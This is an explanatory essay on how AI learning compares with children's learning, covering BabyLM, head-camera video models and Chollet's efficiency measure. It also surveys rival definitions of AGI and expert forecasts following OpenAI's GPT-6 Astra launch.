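Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, question how much BabyLM can reveal about children. Models trained on text meant to be developmentally realistic generally do worse than people on tests of syntax, and the text is often not very realistic. In BabyLM's second edition, only about 10% of the winner's data was speech directed at children. Models also train on the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers originally argued that people can return to remembered language and learn from it again, but Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumption needs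 evidence.

These objections weaken the claim that models learn grammar as children do. They do less to weaken the narrower conclusion that a network without built-in grammar rules can get many grammatical distinctions right after training on 100 million words.

### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Children hear words while looking at things, but BabyLM's text leaves out what they see, so researchers have trained models on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. For SAYCam, the best-known early collection, families recorded three children for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports 194 hours of video from one of them, recorded when the child was 6 to 30 months old.

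In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used about 60 hours of video from that child to train a model to match words with pictures. The model converts each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two occurred together, and less alike otherwise. If "ball" often comes up when a ball is in view, the model gradually links the two. After training, the model could match words to photographs of objects that it had never seen. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes a follow-up with all three children and seven times as much transcribed speech. The result broadly held, though accuracy varied.

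A much larger experiment shows how much this method depends on good vision. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They tested 60 common nouns by giving the model a word and four photographs to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 81.6%. If it always answered correctly for words it had learned and guessed on the rest, it had learned about 45 of the 60.

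However, the part of that model that processed images had already learned from about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. A child who saw one new picture every second, for 4,000 waking hours a year, would need 118 years to see that many. When that part learned only from the children's videos, the model still did better than chance but scored far lower.

Most of what the children heard was of little use for learning nouns. An AI model classified only about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the matching frame, and a check by human raters suggested about 16%. When Frank and colleagues trained their best model only on utterances that referred to something visible, its score rose to 88.8%.

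One-year-olds recognise few of the 60 words, although they have had more experience than the 2,441 hours in the training set. They then improve much faster than the model during their second year. The recordings come mostly from inside homes, and many of the families have high incomes, so other children's input may differ.

Another model learned more from the same kind of video without any language. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, 2026) trained it to predict the rest of a video frame from a tenth of that frame and a complete frame from a fraction of a second earlier. To do this well, the model has to learn how things move. The researchers could then make a small patch of an object appear to shift and see which other parts of the image the model predicted would move with it. Those parts usually belong to the same object.

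After training on 868 hours of video, about three months of a child's waking life, this model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It also did nearly as well as specialised systems at several other visual tasks. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child performed similarly on most of the tasks. The tests did not cover object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, which would require memory over more than two frames.

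According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), Jeffrey Bowers objects that these models learn too differently from children to support conclusions about human minds. For example, the word-learning model of Frank and colleagues went through its video 20 times in random order. Frank and colleagues accept that their model is not a realistic copy of a child. They use it to test whether the link between words and visible objects contains enough information to learn from. For common nouns it apparently does, as long as the learner can already see well.

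### Why children need less language

One explanation is that children inherit some of what they need. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must be born with limits on the grammars they consider. For example, English speakers turn "the boy who is tall is happy" into "is the boy who is tall happy?" A child could wrongly conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, which would give "is the boy who tall is happy?"

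The evidence from models is mixed. In a 2023 experiment, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two types of neural network on transcripts of conversations with children, and both favoured the incorrect rule. This supports Chomsky's argument, but the BabyLM results show that a network can learn a lot of other grammar without such limits.

It is also possible that children inherit a good way of learning, rather than knowledge of grammar or objects. Aw and colleagues tested their model and V-JEPA2, which has a different design, on predicting what happens when a hand pushes or lifts an object. Both were almost perfect when V-JEPA2 had learned from large amounts of other video. When both learned from the children's recordings, only Aw and colleagues' model was almost perfect. A better-designed learner can therefore need much less data, and evolution may have given people a good design.

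A second explanation is that children act on the world. A child can walk round a box to see what is behind it, while a model that learns from video can use only what someone else has filmed. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked while the other rode in a basket that moved with it, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked could use sight normally to guide their movements. This is good evidence that action matters for that skill, but not that it matters for learning words. The model of Aw and colleagues learned to judge depth without acting, although it may have benefited from the choices of the children who wore the cameras.

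Teaching by other people could also help. Frank and colleagues cite research showing that children learn words faster if more of what they hear refers to something in view, and that toddlers who are better at following social cues tend to learn words faster. A child who follows her father's gaze can tell which utterances to learn from, much as the researchers did when they removed the irrelevant ones. BabyLM results have so far not shown this benefit. The 2025 edition let models learn from a larger model's feedback, but according to Gul and colleagues, none of these entries outperformed the Strict track models. This is only weak evidence against social teaching, because written feedback from a language model is a poor substitute for a parent pointing at a dog.

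Evidence that combining several senses helps with learning language is limited. Neither sight nor hearing is essential, since blind children learn to speak and deaf children learn to sign. When BabyLM allowed entrants to add images, none of their models beat the organisers' baselines. However, Frank and colleagues found that word meanings learned from video matched human judgements slightly better than word patterns alone could explain, which suggests that sight helps.

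The most direct evidence concerns how children's learning changes as they grow. Frank analysed parents' reports on the words used by 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word (the chance that she does divided by the chance that she does not) are proportional to her age raised to a power *κ*:

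odds ∝ age<sup>κ</sup>

If each hearing of a word counted equally, *κ* would be 1, and the odds would rise by a factor of 1.2 between 20 and 24 months. Frank estimated *κ* at 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest value raises the odds nearly sevenfold over those four months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

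Language models did not speed up in this way. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard, and their values of *κ* clustered around 1. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing speed improve with age, and because they use the words they know to work out new ones. The order in which they hear language is a less likely reason, because parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and giving models simpler text first has not reliably helped. Parents' reports of spoken words also reflect how well a child can pronounce them, so part of the acceleration may come from better pronunciation rather than faster learning.

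### Evolution and the context window

One reply to all these comparisons is that a child inherits the results of evolution, which tested the designs of countless ancestors over hundreds of millions of years. If we count those ancestors' experience as part of a person's training, a newborn has already had far more "data" than any model.

A newborn's brain is not like a network with random weights. But a human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each storing at most two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. The genome can't contain a record of what a person's ancestors saw and heard, and certainly not the vocabulary of English, since a baby learns whatever language the people around her use. It can pass on a design for the brain and perhaps some simple expectations about objects, faces and speech.

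Models also benefit from earlier work that the token count leaves out. Before a company trains a large model, its researchers have usually tried many designs and kept the ones that learned best. A comparison that counts evolution as part of human learning should also count this work as part of the model's.

Another reply is that models learn quickly once they have been trained. If a user invents a word and defines it in one sentence, a current model can use it correctly in its reply. Developers call this in-context learning. GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding example.

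In-context learning appears to depend on a large amount of earlier training. The BabyLM organisers found that their small models could not do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the parts of a network that support it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 2 to 4 billion words, or 20 to 40 times the usual estimate of 100 million for a child.

Still, the preschooler who learned "ibex" in one day already had years of experience with language. Reasonable comparisons pair a newborn with an untrained network or an adult with a trained model, and the human advantage is much smaller in the second. A trained model would look unfairly quick compared with a newborn, and unfairly slow if its whole training were compared with an adult's single lesson.

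### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy it with more data or by building in the answers. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

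skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is higher when the test differs more from what the system has practised.

Suppose two systems reach the same level at the same new game, and both start with prior knowledge worth 100 units. One needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 9,900. The totals in the denominator are 200 and 10,000, so the first system scores 50 times as high. Extra data lowers a system's score unless it produces a large enough gain in skill.

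Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task. The billions of bits a chess player's eyes receive on a walk do not lower her score at chess, and training on cookery would not lower a model's. This avoids having to choose between counting words and counting raw bits, but someone must then work out how much of the data was relevant. Chollet's full definition relies on the length of the shortest possible computer program for a task, which nobody can calculate in general. His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoid this problem in practice by requiring only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

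One objection to comparing learning data is that users care about what a system can do, not how it learned. A hospital that wants to detect tumours should prefer the more accurate system, even if that system needed a million more scans than a radiologist sees in her career. A developer also pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Dividing 15 trillion training tokens among 150,000 copies gives 100 million tokens per copy, about as much language as a person encounters in childhood.

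Efficiency matters more to users when data is scarce. No company can collect a million scans of a disease that affects 50 people a year. Text is also scarce in some languages. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) collects child-appropriate text in 45 languages, but has only about a million words for some of them. A system that needs trillions of words to become fluent in English may do badly in a language with so little text, unless what it learned from other languages carries over. Skill is therefore the better measure for a known job, while Chollet's measure, efficiency, is more useful for predicting how a system will handle a new one.

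### What lasts after training

People keep learning on the job, but a model's weights do not change during conversations with users, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

AI products can retain experience in other ways, most simply by saving it as text. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user, which the software adds to the context window in later conversations. GPT-6 Astra's notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games are a more recent example. Saved text has some advantages over human memory: it does not fade, a user can read and correct it, and any number of copies of a model can use it.

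Text holds only what somebody thought to write down. After six months in a job, an employee may sense that a customer is about to cancel without being able to explain how she knows. A model's notes would not contain that skill unless the model had noticed the signs and described them. Notes also take up room. An AI agent that saved 10,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context window in 100 days. The software would then have to shorten the notes or search them for relevant passages, and either could leave out something important.

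Developers can also turn experience into skill by training a model further, which changes its weights. A company might train a model on examples of its best customer service, or a developer might use past conversations to train its next model. This training usually happens in batches, and it can damage what the model already knew. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that a model might instead update its weights while it works on the material in its context window. Companies disclose little about their progress on this. If it works, two copies of the same model could behave differently after a month in different offices, which would be a new problem for users.

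## Surveys and definitions: whether human-level is one target

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test. Experts who forecast human-level AI usually define it, but often in different ways, so their dates can differ even when they expect the same progress.

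### The claims of September 2026

Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's made the chips that trained it. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Huang's post also mentioned 400,000 more chips yet to come online, and that he had recently dismissed the term AGI as effectively meaningless. The post was his second announcement of the year that AGI had arrived. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

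Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply but accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten tasks Marcus now asks for look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI.

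Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at" (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*). He may well be right, but such a failure would refute the claim that AGI has arrived only under some definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still fail at something every child can do, if that task has little economic value.

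The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (producing something that the designers cannot explain from the system's design), the Coffee Test (making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and Nilsson's Employment Test (doing the jobs that people are paid to do). Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a set of ten very different tasks, and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

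The comparison doesn't produce a verdict, and the Society's main finding is that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities. Where OpenAI reported scores, they ranged from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

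### Four choices in one phrase

Anyone who calls a system human-level has to decide which people to compare it with, which tasks to include, what conditions apply and how to combine the results.

The standard for "human-level" can vary widely depending on which people it refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The essay *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes weak AGI, which performs at an average human level, from partial AGI, which reaches expert level on most tasks, and full AGI, which can do roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Some definitions count only people who have the skill in question, which can raise the standard considerably. If one adult in ten can play the piano, a system that plays as well as the median pianist outplays half the pianists and all the non-pianists, or 95% of adults.

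Definitions also differ in which tasks they include. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, used it for systems that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves out physical work. Marcus has proposed tests that include cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers economically valuable work, which may leave out some of what people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, once proposed a test for a related idea that has no human baseline and only one task, turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

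Conditions include tools, time and cost. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness, and its best result cost almost $19,000 to produce, according to ARC Prize. That cost matters if a system has to be cheaper than a person, but not if it only has to be able to learn the games. Some definitions count only work that AI has actually taken over. The date AI reaches human level would then depend on law, ethics and public opinion as well as ability.

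Finally, the same results can rank differently when scored by their average, their minimum or the number of tasks passed, as the ten-ability AGI score showed. The table compares four definitions on each choice.

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Conditions | Combining results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel | "People", not specified | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | Not stated | Not stated |
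| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not specified | Economically valuable work | High autonomy | Better at most of the work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Tests of ten mental abilities | Time limits on some tests | Average of ten scores |
| "Competent AGI" in DeepMind's levels | Median of adults with the skill | Non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | Ability is enough without deployment | Minimum over most tasks |

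### DeepMind's levels

The last definition comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a useful one should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. In their view, an AGI need not think like a human or be conscious. They also wanted a series of stages rather than a single threshold, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by level of automation.

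Their scheme has two dimensions. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it performs at that level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the standards for all the levels.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None (a calculator, for example) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
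| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach a level on a narrow set of tasks or across a wide range of them. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow system at level 4. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Emerging" overall, because they were competent at short essays and simple programs but not yet at most tasks. That rating is now three years old. They considered "Competent AGI" the closest match for many earlier definitions, but thought the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to level 4. By this reading, Brockman could have meant either of two levels that are far apart.

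The rule of taking the minimum over "most" tasks is ambiguous because "most" has no fixed threshold. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the 99th, 99th, 98th, 97th, 95th, 92nd, 60th, 55th, 20th and 10th percentiles of skilled adults. If "most" means six tests, the minimum of its six best scores is the 92nd percentile and the system is Expert. If "most" means eight, the minimum is the 55th percentile and the system is Competent. If "most" means nine, the minimum is the 20th percentile and the system is Emerging.

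Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, so they propose five levels of breadth as well, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with making generality explicit, but notes that no institution has an agreed procedure for revising them or choosing the benchmarks. A company and its critics could therefore use the same scheme and still rate a new model differently, though they would have to state which tasks they counted, which Huang did not do.

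### Five abilities, five dates

These choices matter because progress is uneven. In an invented example, five abilities each have a score on which 100 is the human level, and every score rises by five points a year.

| Ability | Reaches human level | Score in 2022 | Score in 2028 | Score in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 2022 | 100 | 130 | 165 |
| Mathematics | 2025 | 85 | 115 | 150 |
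| Programming | 2027 | 75 | 105 | 140 |
| Running a long project | 2031 | 55 | 85 | 120 |
| Learning on the job | 2035 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| **Average** | **2028** | **70** | **100** | **135** |

People can agree completely about what the system can do in every year and still disagree about when it reaches human level. The date is 2035 if the system must match people in everything, 2027 if it must match them in most of the five abilities, and 2028 if the average is what counts. A government worried about the first large effects on society might need to act in 2022, if answering questions well is enough to cause them.

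The system is not exactly human-level in all five abilities on any of these dates. In 2028 its average score is exactly 100, but none of its individual scores is. It is 30 points above people at factual questions and 35 points below them at learning on the job. By 2035, when it matches people in its weakest ability, it exceeds them in the other four by 20 to 65 points.

Real abilities do not improve at the same steady rate, and how much the definitions disagree depends on how far apart in time the abilities reach 100. If all five had done so within a few months of one another, the definitions would have given nearly the same date. The evidence so far suggests wide gaps. Computers passed people at arithmetic decades ago, while language models still lag behind people at learning on the job. *From AGI to ASI* likewise concludes that, because AI is already superhuman in many respects, the first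 system to match the median person on most tasks will be superhuman on many of them.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is the wrong goal. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and planning, and people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, one of the greatest chess players in history. An ordinary computer can easily beat him, so they conclude that people in general are bad at chess and Carlsen is merely less bad.

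They then test well-known definitions of AGI against three requirements: the goal must be achievable, consistent with the word "general", and measurable. Definitions that cover every possible task fail the first. They base this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method does better than all others on every possible problem. Definitions limited to human abilities fail the second because human abilities are not general. OpenAI's definition fails the third because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

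Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered an earlier version of the argument in December 2025. He said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general" because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with their limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

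Both sides can be right about people, because they use "general" to mean different things. Human abilities are narrow compared with all possible problems and very broad compared with those of a chess program or a dog. Most of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise refer only to the second kind of breadth, so the charge of inconsistency is mainly an objection to the name. The theorem is also weaker support than it seems, because most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the tasks people care about share a lot of structure, and one system might learn to do all of those well.

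Their argument against copying the human profile is stronger. They point out that an AI system that predicts protein structures doesn't need to do laundry, and that some useful tasks are beyond any person. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

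This new target still leaves most of the four choices open. "Exceed people" requires a human baseline, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to decide which tasks are useful. Speed of learning also varies between tasks. A system might learn a new game in an hour but take a year to learn to calm an angry customer, so its learning speeds could be as uneven as its skills.

### No single moment

At a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said that "we can escape this vision of an AGI moment" if AI remains brilliant at some things and very weak at others (Das, *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*). He called for careful evaluation of what each system can do, because an uneven system could already have dangerous abilities while people are still waiting for it to become human-level.

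*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws the same practical lesson. It argues that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, because abilities don't all emerge at once, and recommends watching three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system might not count as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car, yet still threaten national security.

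Bengio also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which sums ten abilities into one score. The two positions are compatible, because that paper recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total. A government could use the total to follow overall progress and the separate scores to decide when to act.

Morris and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, keep the idea of AGI but treat it as a floor, the level a system reaches across most abilities. Individual abilities can rise above the floor as spikes. "Human-level" then describes the floor and little else, so a human-level system need not be human-like. In the invented example, the floor across all five abilities reaches the human level in 2035, with four spikes above it.

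They think both measurements are necessary. A system with a very low floor is unlikely to change much, however good it is at mathematics, because most work also requires some memory and planning. But a forecaster who tracks only the floor could miss a spike that transforms one industry years before AGI. They expect the unevenness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might find its own weak points and train them away. If that happened, the gaps between the dates would shrink and a single target would make more sense.

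Goertzel also considers the human level "an arbitrary point", as he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Many early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it and keep improving.

An arbitrary or vague target can still be useful, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving holds that a vague one can give a clear direction from far away. A driver who leaves Paris for "the Alps" does not need to know which mountain she is going to until she gets close, because the first few hundred kilometres are much the same. Similarly, when AI could barely write a paragraph, researchers could agree that better memory, reasoning and planning would all bring it closer to human level. Existing systems now count as AGI under some definitions but not others, so the vagueness is a much greater problem than it was ten years ago.

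### The argument that human-level AI already exists

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* seven months before Astra, argued that language models already had general intelligence. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, which is the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a person can do. Since nobody expects one person to do all of these tasks, they argue, general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject.

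According to Johnson, in the University of California's account, the article sets out three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad, along with competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The article concludes that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that people routinely credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

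Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but that clear cases don't need one. A person clearly has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. The argument works only if language models are also a clear case, and replies from philosophers suggest that they are not.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. In principle, an enormous table could store a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know the answer came from a human brain, which he considers relevant evidence. The objection has force against the claim that models are intelligent, which may depend on how they produce their answers. But most definitions of AGI require only that models can do what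 people do, and the objection is much weaker against that claim.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, thinks the article's choice of tasks shifts. It starts with almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. When critics point out that some of these involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement as a bias towards humans. They could have excluded movement from the start, as DeepMind's levels do, which would have made their conclusion clearer but narrower.

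The dispute also covers speed and data. Chen and colleagues do not count speed or efficiency as part of intelligence. They consider a chess master who took ten years to reach that level as good as one who took a single year. Kenny Easwaran, also a philosopher, suggests that intelligent behaviour has to suit the circumstances, which presumably includes being fast enough. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher quoted by Musser, says a truly intelligent machine would reason better than a person after reading far less. Existing models would easily meet Easwaran's standard on many tasks, but they would fail Bach's because they have read vastly more than any person.

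### What the surveys asked

Forecasts differ for the same reasons. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can, said in February 2026 that it was still five to eight years away. The two forecasts come from different people using different definitions, so they can't show whether the men disagree about the technology. Surveys can separate the two effects by asking similar people different questions, or different people the same question.

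The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

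The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Because assignment was random, the two groups differed only by chance, so the questions must have caused nearly all of this 69-year difference.

The order of the two forecasts is also strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers put it much later, which suggests that the wording changed how they thought about the problem. They may have pictured puzzles and exams when they read "every task", and surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation". Those who answered the second question also had to think about several particular occupations first. Some of the 69 years therefore comes from how people imagine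 the future rather than from a real difference between the two targets.

Forecasts even depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50% and others for the chance by a given year, and the second group gave later forecasts.

### Who was asked

The first of these surveys, from 2016, shows both effects in one sample. Its 352 respondents had published at two major conferences the year before. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that machines could do every job within about 120 years. The change of wording therefore moved the forecast by about 75 years. On the first question, researchers from Asia gave 30 years and those from North America gave 74, a difference of 44 years. The two groups may also differ in age, specialism or employer, so region may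 not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that the choice of respondents, like the wording, can move a forecast by decades.

A more recent survey found a smaller effect. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasts) when AGI would arrive. It used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

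Those years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance would reach 50% only after 2050. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

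The superforecasters' 2047 matches the year AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence, but the two surveys asked about different things. AI Impacts included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute asked about non-physical occupations and assumed AGI would arrive this century. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in between.

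### Two questions on Metaculus

Two popular questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have detailed rules that show how much a definition can add. In the easier one, people forecast when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system has to pass a fairly simple Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT (a US college admission test), and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

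The harder question is about the first "general" system, which must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score high on a large exam covering many subjects, and get 90% on interview-level programming problems. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.

In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the easier milestone in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the harder one in October 2032. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, so most of the four-year gap likely comes from the definitions. For both questions, a system must meet every requirement to count, so one that programs superbly but can't build the model car wouldn't resolve the harder question.

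The easier question requires that the system have seen no more than a few SAT exams in training. Models trained on much of the internet have presumably seen many more, so a system could be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still not qualify. Part of the wait until 2028 may therefore be because of how companies train their models, or because nobody has bothered to run the exact test, rather than because the models lack the ability.

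The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids some of this by dating several milestones separately. One is an "automated coder" that could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. A later one is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the same forecasters date both, their forecasts show how long they expect AI to take to get from the first to the second. The forecasts depend partly on METR's time horizons, which the group estimated in April 2026 to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Those horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are better evidence about the automated coder than about the later system.
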